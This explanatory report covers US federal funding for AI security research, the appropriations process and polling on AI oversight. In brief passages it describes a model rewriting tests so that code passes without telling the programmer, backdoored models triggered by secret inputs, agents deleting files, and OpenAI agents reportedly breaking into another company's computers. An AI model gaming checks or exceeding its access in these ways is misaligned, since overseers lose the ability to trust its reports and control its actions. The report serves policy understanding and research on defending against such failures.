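# Public support for a national AI security effort and the case for federal research funding

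## What counts as AI security research, and how does the US government fund research?

AI security research is the study of how to protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and how to protect people from harmful actions by those systems. It draws on computer security, machine learning and hardware engineering. Much of the US expertise is in universities, start-ups and the frontier companies (those that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models). Several federal agencies also do or fund some of the work, and Congress is debating whether the government should fund more of it.

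AI security overlaps with AI safety and alignment. AI safety is the wider aim of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by acting against their operators' intentions. Alignment is the narrower aim of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A model can be secure against theft but still pursue the wrong goal, or the reverse.

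### Three kinds of work

Some AI security research protects models from outsiders. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored in a very large file. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. Some researchers work on confidential computing, which uses chips that shield the data they are processing even from the people who run the machine. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, groups confidential computing with access controls and specialized hardware as ways to keep weights safe. Research on protecting models also covers tampering. For example, an attacker might plant a backdoor so that a model behaves normally until it encounters a secret trigger.

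Other research tries to make the models themselves reliable and aligned. For example, a model asked to repair code so that it passes a set of tests might instead rewrite the tests without telling the programmer. Researchers build evaluations (controlled trials of a model's behaviour) to measure how often this happens, then look for training methods that make an honest repair more likely. As Kraprayoon notes, larger models develop abilities and habits that researchers did not predict, so part of this work is basic science.

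The third kind uses AI to defend systems other than AI. In August 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced its part in a national programme of AI for science. NIST describes one of its two projects as a two-year effort with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation to develop AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) that detect cyberattacks and repair the damage at very high speed. The agents would protect power grids, water treatment plants, hospitals and banks.

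Agents also make these categories harder to separate. When an agent deletes a company's files, it is a security failure if an attacker hijacked the agent and an alignment failure if the agent misread its goal. The remedy may be the same in both cases, such as limiting which files the agent can touch.

Specialists have not agreed on the vocabulary either. In April 2026 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a two-day meeting on research priorities at the request of the National Science Foundation (NSF). The agenda of *Securing AI Systems* (2026) set aside an hour and forty minutes of the first morning to work out what "AI security" covers and how it differs from ordinary cybersecurity and AI safety.

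### From "safety" to "security"

Government officials have moved from "safety" to "security" faster than specialists have. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The new office was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The administration had come to associate "safety" with regulation, while "security" fitted national defence and competition with other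 countries.

People disagree about how much changed besides the name. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the renaming marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The duties listed in Lutnick's announcement partly support his view, since they include guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. But the office kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, which was part of what people had meant by AI safety. In May 2026, NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other bodies, also dropped "Safety" from its name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Its six planned task groups still include one on risks and impacts and another on bias and the limitations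 of generative tools.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints much of the text. For now, the new term has the same definition that federal law gives artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's budget documents from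 earlier in 2026 use the old name.

Accurate estimates of government spending on AI security can differ widely because they use different definitions. Suppose an agency has $100 million of relevant projects: $10 million to protect model weights, $30 million to make models reliable and aligned, and $60 million for AI tools that guard power grids. An analyst who counts only the protection of AI systems would report $10 million. One who also counts reliability and alignment would report $40 million. A press office that counts every project with both "AI" and "security" in its description would report $100 million.

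Real budgets have the same problem. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, lists artificial intelligence and "Cybersecurity & Privacy" as separate priorities, and a project on AI that detects intruders could fall under either. Also, since September 2026, some pages on agency websites have used "SI" instead of "AI", so a search for "AI" will miss them.

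### The agencies

NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, works on how to test AI systems and develops guidelines and standards for them. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST web page that long predates the order but now has the new term as its title, describes research, testing and standards as the core of the agency's role. CAISI, the NIST office that tests advanced models, makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

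NSF pays outside researchers, most of them at universities, for basic research. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of research in the field. One of NSF's AI institutes, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studies AI agents for cyber defence.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds riskier projects with military uses. Its programme managers choose a hard technical goal and pay companies and universities to reach it. DARPA's Information Innovation Office is its closest to this field, and had more than 50 programmes under the director who left in September 2025.

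The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories, which have some of the government's largest computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. It can do research there as well as pay outsiders to do it. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, pipelines and similar systems defend their networks. It publishes advice on using AI securely, and it mainly uses research rather than funding it.

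### The path of a research dollar

The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, but work on each year's budget begins long before. To get money for testing AI models, for example, NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB fits all the agencies' requests to the president's priorities, and the president sends a single budget to Congress. The timeline in Gates and Szakal covers three fiscal years: a spending plan for 2026, bills in Congress for 2027 and a request in preparation for 2028.

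The president's budget request is a proposal, and Congress can ignore it. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested no funding for NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers. The House version of the spending bill would give it $175 million, the same as the year before.

Congress funds agencies and programmes in two steps, according to Saturno's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff. An authorization is a law that creates or continues an agency or programme. It may set how much Congress may later spend, but it provides no money. An appropriation is a law that provides money by allowing an agency to enter into commitments and make payments from the Treasury. Different committees write the two kinds of law. In June 2026, for example, the House science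 committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would not itself give CAISI any money.

Congress funds federal research through twelve annual appropriations bills. The House and Senate each prepare their own versions, and both must pass identical text before the president can sign it. AI security has no bill of its own. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds NIST and NSF (James, 2026, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*). The defence bill funds DARPA, the energy and water bill funds the Energy Department, and the homeland security bill funds CISA. A lawmaker who wants a single national programme therefore has to persuade four sets of appropriators.

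Appropriations laws mostly provide money in large accounts. The administration's 2027 request for NIST's main research account is $729.2 million, and CAISI is a small part of it. The appropriations committees direct sums within an account by publishing an explanatory statement alongside the final bill. The statement contains tables and instructions, such as "not less than" a certain amount for a named office. It is usually not law, but agencies tend to follow it closely because the same committees will decide their money the next year. A programme that appears only in the explanatory statement has a weaker legal claim than one that appears in the act.

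Congress often passes funding bills after the fiscal year has started. According to James, the president signed the 2026 bill for NIST and NSF on 23 January 2026, almost four months late. When a bill is late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's funding level. If an agency has neither a regular bill nor a stopgap in force, much of its work stops. Congress can also pass supplemental appropriations for urgent needs, such as natural disasters and military operations (Congressional Research Service, *The Appropriations Process*).

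The US government began fiscal year 2027 on stopgap funding. By 24 November 2026, the House had passed three of the twelve regular appropriations bills and the Senate had passed none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The stopgap expires on 11 December, and Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The Office of Management and Budget has asked for an extension to 31 March.

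Continuing resolutions restrict new programmes the most. A programme that had $10 million last year can keep spending at that rate, but these laws normally forbid agencies to start activities that the previous year's money did not cover. Congress can write an exception, called an "anomaly", into the resolution for a particular programme. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), for example, mentions a request for an extra $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme. A new AI testing project would have to compete for an exception with other programmes, including those for spacecraft and submarines.

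Once a regular appropriation becomes law, the agency draws up a plan for dividing the money among its offices and projects, and the executive branch reviews the plan. Delay at this stage can matter as much as a cut, because most appropriations expire. Democratic appropriators have objected in particular to "pocket rescissions", in which the White House asks Congress to cancel money so late in the year that it lapses before Congress has answered.

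The agency can then award the money to researchers in several ways. NSF usually uses grants, which support projects that the researchers have largely designed themselves. A contract buys a defined product or service, such as a secure test facility. Agencies with the legal power to do so can also use "other transactions", flexible agreements that skip many of the ordinary contracting rules, or offer a prize for the first team to solve a problem. When the agency signs, it obligates the money, meaning it binds itself to pay, though the payments may be spread over several years.

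### A $20 million programme that receives nothing

Suppose Congress creates a Model Protection Programme at NIST and authorizes $20 million for its first year. Headlines report a $20 million programme. The table shows what could happen next. All the figures are invented.

| Step | What happens | Money NIST can spend on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The law creates the programme and permits up to $20 million | $0 |
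| President's request | The president asks for $12 million | $0 |
| House bill | The House includes $8 million | $0 |
| Senate bill | The Senate includes nothing | $0 |
| Continuing resolution | Agencies stay at last year's level, which for this programme was nothing | $0 |
| Final appropriation | Negotiators drop the House's $8 million | $0 |

Congress may fund an authorized programme at less than the authorized sum "or not at all", as Saturno puts it, even if the authorization specifies "not less than" a certain amount. NIST could not pay for the programme with money that Congress had provided for another purpose, such as repairs to its buildings. It could draw on another appropriation only if the wording were broad enough to cover the work, and that would leave less money for other projects. Any duties that the law placed on NIST would remain in force, so if the law required a yearly report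 to Congress on model theft, NIST would still have to submit it.

Congress can also fund a programme without authorizing it first. The requirement to authorize before appropriating comes from House and Senate rules. A member can enforce it by raising an objection during debate, and the House can waive it. If an appropriation for an unauthorized programme becomes law, the agency may spend the money. CAISI, for example, was already running on appropriated money when the House science committee took up the bill to write it into law.

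## Do Americans support a national effort on AI security, and would they pay for it?

Most Americans want the government to do more about the risks of AI. In national polls from 2025 and 2026, roughly 60% to 80% of respondents favoured stricter rules or safety tests, usually with majorities in both parties. In 2023, 85% supported a joint effort by government, industry and universities to make AI safe and secure. Support for spending is much weaker. In a University of Wisconsin survey from October 2025, 46.5% supported federal funding for research involving AI, a category wide enough to include medical research and self-driving cars. We found no poll specifically about federal funding for AI security research, although one may exist.

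### A joint effort

In the MITRE-Harris Poll of July 2023, 85% of US adults supported what MITRE described as "a nationwide effort across government, industry, and academia to make AI safe and secure". MITRE, a nonprofit that now works with NIST on AI agents for cyber defence, sponsored the poll. The sample was 2,063 adults, according to Axios' *Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks* (2023). Support barely differed by party. TV Tech's *Survey* reported that 87% of Democrats, 85% of independents and 82% of Republicans were in favour.

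The proposal is hard to object to in that form because it specifies no cost, agency or project, and almost everyone wants its goal. Respondents could say yes whether they thought AI companies should pay for everything or wanted a large new federal laboratory. Still, the result suggests that in 2023 few Americans objected in principle to officials, companies and academics working together on the problem.

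MITRE had an interest in the poll's result because a national effort would probably bring it work. It runs federally funded research centres, according to Editor & Publisher's *Public trust in AI technology declines amid release of consumer AI tools*. The poll is also more than three years old, and people have since become more worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. More worry could raise support for a joint effort or lower trust in the companies and officials who would run it.

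Support was lower in the closest later poll question. In November 2024, Morning Consult surveyed 4,005 adults for TechNet, a technology industry group. Axios reported that 62% supported AI companies and the government working together to advance "responsible AI development". This question did not mention universities, and "responsible development" could mean faster progress as easily as greater safety. Because the two questions differ so much, the 23-point gap does not show that support fell.

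### Rules and safety tests

Pollsters have asked about rules much more often, and some of their questions involve a tradeoff. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, asked adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or favor the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose keeping the rules, 9% chose faster development, and 11% were unsure.

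That choice is more informative than MITRE's question because respondents had to give something up, but they gave up speed, not money. "Data security" is also broad enough that someone worried about leaked medical records and someone worried about stolen model weights would both have chosen the rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

Respondents chose rules even though 79% of them said in the same survey that it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter regulation against possibly losing the lead to China, and a majority preferred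 stricter regulation (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

Gallup and its partner surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68% call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025, while trust in it remains low. Two-thirds support on-the-job training in AI skills. The summary gives no new figure for whether people prefer rules for AI or faster development.

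In early 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of respondents thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done "too little". The difference may come from the answer choices. Annenberg's respondents could say that the government had done "about the right amount", and 26% did. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, so people with mild views had to pick a side or give no opinion.

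Two other organizations asked about more specific proposals. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, hired YouGov to survey 1,000 Americans on 7 May 2026. The White House was then considering a formal review of new AI models before their release. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported the plan and 4% opposed it.

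*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that argues for government oversight of advanced AI. In the poll, 78% chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation, and 66% chose them over a ban on more powerful systems. Respondents also favoured mandatory safety testing before release, by 71% to 13%.

Fox News, whose polls are run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, asked a more general question. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80% of respondents said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

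| Poll | Dates and sample | Position | For / against / other (%) | Support by party (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80 / 9 / 11 | Dem. 88, Ind. 79, Rep. 79 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 Feb.–20 Mar. 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65 / 8 / 26 | Dem. 77, Ind. 72, Rep. 53 |
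| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 Mar. 2026, 1,397 adults | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74 / 13 / 13 | Dem. 88, Ind. 80, Rep. 59 |
| Institute for Family Studies | 7 May 2026, 1,000 people | White House should vet AI systems for safety | 82 / 4 / 14 | Harris voters 79, Trump voters 90 |
| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public ahead of innovation | 80 / 19 / – | Dem. 83, Ind. 82, Rep. 77 |
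| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 78 / 8 / 14 | Dem. 82, Rep. 77 |

Advocacy groups paid for some of these polls, but the general finding does not depend on them. Quinnipiac and Annenberg do not campaign on AI, and both found that most Americans, including most Republicans, wanted more regulation. Quinnipiac conducted its poll by dialling random telephone numbers.

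The size of the party gap is less certain. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", and on its main safety questions the parties were two to six points apart. Annenberg found a gap of 24 points, and Quinnipiac found one of 29. One likely reason is that Annenberg and Quinnipiac asked people to judge the government's performance while a Republican was president, so some Republicans may have been defending him. The Institute for Family Studies found a gap in the opposite direction when its question credited the plan to the White House, with Trump voters 11 points more favourable than Harris voters. When it asked about safety evaluations without mentioning the White House, support was about equal between the two groups.

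Few of these questions concern AI security in the narrow sense of protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. The closest comes from a January 2025 online survey of 1,228 people by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for companies that develop advanced AI, "to protect this technology from theft by foreign adversaries". Support was 68%, with 9% opposed and 23% unsure, and was similar among Democrats (68%) and Republicans (66%). After AIPI gave respondents an argument on each side, including that the standards would be burdensome and deter innovation, support slipped to 64% and opposition rose to 15%. Support was strong both times, but the companies would pay for this protection.

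### How wording changes the answers

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways in June 2026, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The lowest figure came from asking whether respondents supported or opposed national security testing of the most capable models. The highest came from asking them to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing the use of AI to create bioweapons, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few people would choose an option that seems to do nothing to prevent bioweapons, so the 59% figure is a better guide to support for federal testing. It is still well over twice the 23% who were opposed.

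In the same poll, support for banning data centres (the large buildings that house the computers for AI) depended on the alternative offered. When respondents had to choose between banning them from their area and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails, including safety requirements and job protections, 38% chose the ban.

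People are also less sure when asked about institutions rather than principles. In AIPI's January 2025 poll, 56% supported a law to make the US AI Safety Institute (the earlier name of CAISI) permanent, 12% were opposed and 32% were unsure. When AIPI then described a bill that would also set up testing facilities, prize competitions and shared datasets, 47% supported it and 38% were unsure. Some respondents may have disliked the extra activities, but the earlier question's much longer description of the institute's mission may also explain the difference.

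In June 2026, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported authorizing the federal testing office. In January 2025, when the office was still called an institute, the figures were 63% and 48%. Republicans may have become more supportive after the Trump administration renamed the office and gave it new duties, but the later poll covered only likely voters, so the two samples are not directly comparable. Authorization also provides no money, so a respondent could support it without wanting a larger budget.

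Support for oversight does not always mean confidence in the government. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, allowing more than one answer, 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies themselves. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), a January poll of 1,005 registered voters, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

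Gallup asked respondents who should do the tests but did not ask them to decide who would pay. These answers could therefore support a programme in which either the government or companies pay universities or independent laboratories to do the testing.

### AI against other issues

A poll about AI alone cannot show how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. In Fox News' May 2026 poll, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but they could have said the same about hospitals, rents or the border.

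In an NBC News exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reports the same total of 56% in early figures from a national sample of 79,668. It labels the issue "AI & data centers" and lists four others that ranked higher. Government corruption was crucial or major for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war with Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%.

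Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) conclude in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". For an issue that hardly featured in earlier campaigns, 56% is high. But the survey item covered AI and data centres together, so voters who feared runaway AI, voters who feared higher electricity bills and voters who wanted more data centres for the jobs would all have given the same answer.

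Good evidence suggests that many voters were thinking about the buildings themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. When Quinnipiac offered those opponents three reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) does find that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good were opposed to local data centres, but this link does not show which concern came first.

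The local votes on data centres have similar limits as evidence. Measures to restrict them won in most places, but Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio. Some were bans, and others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Cato, a libertarian think tank, is generally sceptical of regulation, but its point about the ballot measures is sound. The votes were about where to put data centres, so they provide little evidence of how people view research to secure the AI models inside them.

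Candidates have some reason to take a position on AI safety. A Quinnipiac poll released around the end of September found that nearly three-quarters of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But the question covered only one issue, and voters who prefer stricter guardrails may still choose a candidate based on another, such as food prices.

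AI is also not yet closely tied to either party. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", a larger share than in any other area. Members of Congress may find it easier to cooperate on AI because they have fewer fixed positions to defend. The result also suggests that many people's views are not firm and that a partisan fight could change them.

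### Federal money for AI research

The best evidence on spending comes from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults conducted online from 7 to 16 October 2025. Respondents used a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to rate three statements beginning "Overall, I support". The first was about research that involves AI, the second about federal funding for that research, and the third about industry funding for it.

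| Respondents support... | Agree (%) | Neither (%) | Disagree (%) | Agree, by party (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research involving AI | 61.2 | 19.4 | 19.4 | No usable figures |
| Federal funding for it | 46.5 | 21.3 | 32.2 | Dem. 54.3, Ind. 39.2, Rep. 44.6 |
| Industry funding for it | 52.1 | 23.7 | 24.2 | Dem. 56.7, Ind. 47.1, Rep. 52.7 |

(The party table for research in the Wisconsin report repeats the figures for federal funding, apparently by mistake.)

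Support for federal funding is 14.7 points lower than support for the research itself. The same people answered both questions in the same survey, so differences between samples cannot explain the drop. Some people who support the research evidently do not want the government to pay for it. Support for industry funding is only 9.1 points lower than support for the research.

Supporters of federal funding still outnumber opponents by about 14 points, but they feel less strongly. Only 6.8% strongly agreed, while 10.8% strongly disagreed, and about half of the supporters agreed "somewhat".

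Sampling error is unlikely to explain why the 46.5% share falls short of a majority. At 95% confidence, the usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.465 and n = 2,519, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a range of 44.6% to 48.4%.

The formula applies to a simple random sample in which everyone selected takes part. The Wisconsin team used an online panel, whose members have agreed to take surveys and may differ from other people in unmeasured ways. Pollsters usually correct for known differences by weighting some respondents more than others, which makes the result less precise. For example, the formula gives a margin of 2.6 points for Quinnipiac's 1,397 adults, but Quinnipiac reports 3.3 because it accounts for its sample design. If the Wisconsin margin grew by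 the same proportion, it would be about 2.5 points, and the range would be 44% to 49%.

A margin of error does not account for the wording of a question or changes in opinion since the survey. The Wisconsin statement does not mention a sum of money, a tax or another programme that would lose funding, any of which might have lowered support. It also does not mention any benefit, which might have raised support. The survey took place before most of the events of 2026, including the midterm campaign and the White House's turn towards testing models.

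Attitudes to science seem to matter more than party. The Wisconsin team grouped people by how far they trust science, defer to scientists on public decisions and expect science to benefit society. Support for federal funding was 62.2% in the highest group and 32.0% in the lowest, a gap of 30 points, compared with 10 points between Democrats and Republicans. Support was also higher among people with a four-year degree (54.5%) than among those who had not gone beyond high school (35.2%). Adults aged 18 to 25 were evenly split, with 37.0% on each side.

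"Research that involves artificial intelligence" is far broader than AI security. Before the questions, the survey described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and film recommendations, and mentioned its use in medicine, the military and law enforcement. Someone could oppose federal money for research on all these uses and still want the government to study how to stop the theft of dangerous models. Respondents favoured safety, transparency and accountability when asked to pick the principles that should guide AI research. Security research might therefore be more popular than AI research in general, but the survey did not test this.

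Opposition was much stronger in an earlier poll that named a large sum. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, and Accountable Tech, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, surveyed 1,225 likely voters on 26 and 27 June 2024. They asked about a proposal by a bipartisan group of senators to spend nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money on AI research and development. Fairclough reports in *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn't Fund AI Innovation* that three in five voters opposed it, including 54% of Democrats, 63% of independents and 66% of Republicans.

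The pollsters then told voters that advocates wanted Congress to make AI companies follow safety guidelines before it funded the research. Given a choice between funding the research regardless and withholding the money until the guidelines were in place, 73% chose to withhold it. Voters who opposed the spending outright had no option to reject it entirely, and if they all chose to withhold the money, they would account for about 60 of the 73 points. The result therefore doesn't show that 73% would support the spending once the guidelines existed. After voters read about lobbying by AI companies, opposition to the $32 billion rose by 8 points.

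Opposition was about 60% in the Data for Progress poll and 32% in the Wisconsin survey. Many differences between the two could have contributed to this gap. Data for Progress stated the amount, said taxpayers would pay it, and described the purpose as developing AI. It also surveyed likely voters, more than a year before the Wisconsin survey. Its sponsors wanted to show that safety laws should come first, and they chose the facts that voters read before the later questions.

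The mention of taxpayers probably does not explain the gap by itself. *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (Georgia CEO, 2026) reports that nearly 7 in 10 Americans wanted Congress to invest more taxpayer dollars in science and technology. The question named no sum, and the survey's sponsor, Research!America, lobbies for medical research and wanted a high figure. Still, people seem more willing to pay for science in general than for the growth of an industry they distrust. That would give supporters of AI security research reason to present it as protection for the public, and opponents reason to call it a subsidy for AI companies.

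In a January 2025 poll, AIPI told respondents that NIST was "strapped for federal funding" and asked about an independent foundation to support its work. Support was 43%, with 18% opposed and 39% unsure. It was somewhat higher among Democrats (48%) than Republicans (40%). The foundation would accept private and philanthropic money, which might appeal to people who oppose federal spending, so the 43% cannot count as support for a larger federal budget.

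In the same poll, AIPI asked which of two approaches would better help the US stay ahead of China in AI. Export controls and security requirements were chosen by 45% of respondents, while 25% chose subsidies with less regulation. Because the second option combined subsidies with less regulation, the results don't show which of the two made it less popular.

Several polls suggest that Americans would rather companies paid. The Wisconsin respondents preferred industry funding to federal funding by 5.6 points. In MITRE's 2023 poll, 81% thought industry should invest more in AI assurance, meaning tests and other evidence that a system is safe and works as intended. MITRE's key findings include no matching figure for government spending. In July 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults to choose any number of seven policy ideas. The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was to tax AI companies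 and data centres and pay the money to all Americans as a dividend (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). A government that raised such a tax could spend some of it on security research, but that would leave less for the dividend.

A pollster could test support for security research fairly cheaply. They might ask half of a random sample, "Should the federal government spend $100 million a year on research to protect AI systems from theft and misuse?" The other half would hear the same question, plus a sentence explaining that the money would come from other federal research. Because chance would decide who heard which version, a large difference between the halves would show how much support depends on leaving out the cost. In a country of about 340 million people, $100 million is roughly 30 cents per person, while the $32 billion in the 2024 poll is about $94.

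## Why might AI security need companies, government and universities to work together?

In MITRE's 2023 poll, 85% of Americans supported a joint effort, but the poll didn't tell them what each partner would do. Supporters usually argue that no sector has everything the work needs. AI companies have the models and the records of what has gone wrong with them. The government has intelligence on attackers and legal powers that companies lack. Universities have researchers with time for basic questions. The argument is strong for protection against foreign intelligence services but weaker for mistakes that a company could correct by itself. OpenAI made several such mistakes before its AI agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026.

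### What each sector has and lacks

Frontier companies control the newest models, the computing power to run them at scale and the logs that record how they behave. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues argue that few established channels exist for sharing this knowledge. A failure at one company can therefore stay unknown to the others until it happens to them too.

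The companies know much less about who is attacking them. Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer who then applies for a job at an AI company. He has no criminal record and his former employers speak well of him, so a commercial background check finds nothing. A government investigator could examine his finances and foreign contacts, and might already have a file on the officer who recruited him. As real examples, Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs in the US.

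Government agencies can collect intelligence on foreign hackers, but they depend on companies for much of what they know about new models. CAISI narrows this gap through voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often give the testers a version with reduced or no safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet, argues that this kind of contact is not enough and that officials and companies need a joint centre to pool data and analyse AI threats.

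Universities rarely have access to unreleased models or enough computing power to build comparable ones. But academics can spend years on research that yields no product, and they can publish results that a company would rather keep private. They also train many of the people companies and agencies later hire. Some academics rely on AI companies for grants or computing time, which limits their independence.

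### Could companies reach Security Level 5 alone?

RAND's scale for protecting AI models runs from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 (SL5). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a system at SL5 could withstand attacks by the most capable states, whether through the network, the building, the staff or the suppliers. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3, which protects against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and SL4, which protects against highly sophisticated ones, in two to three years. They expect private investment to be enough for both. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years, and they consider government support essential to reaching it.

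They argue that each extra layer of protection costs the company more, while much of the benefit goes to the country. They also argue that companies may not be able to reach SL5 alone, because it requires isolated computing sites, counterintelligence against infiltrators, and practice attacks by people with a government's tools and knowledge.

Some of these requirements depend on the government more than others. A rich company can achieve physical isolation without government help by buying land, hiring guards and running computers with no outside connection. But no company can lawfully run a spy inside a foreign intelligence service, or read classified reports on which of its employees that service hopes to recruit. If SL5 includes protection against such recruitment, companies need the government for at least that part. "Government support" could mean anything from regular intelligence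 briefings to a federally owned data centre, and the costs would differ enormously.

The five-year figure is an expert judgement about something nobody is known to have built. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if others adopt the paper's recommendations. RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers and told them about the conflict of interest.

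AI companies could also make a lot of progress on security with their own money and staff before they would need the state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts every company below SL3, while *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter and a weaker source, puts the frontier companies at about SL3. But if officials waited three years for companies to reach SL4 and only then started on the parts that need government, reaching SL5 could take much longer than the five years that Gekker and colleagues give as a minimum.

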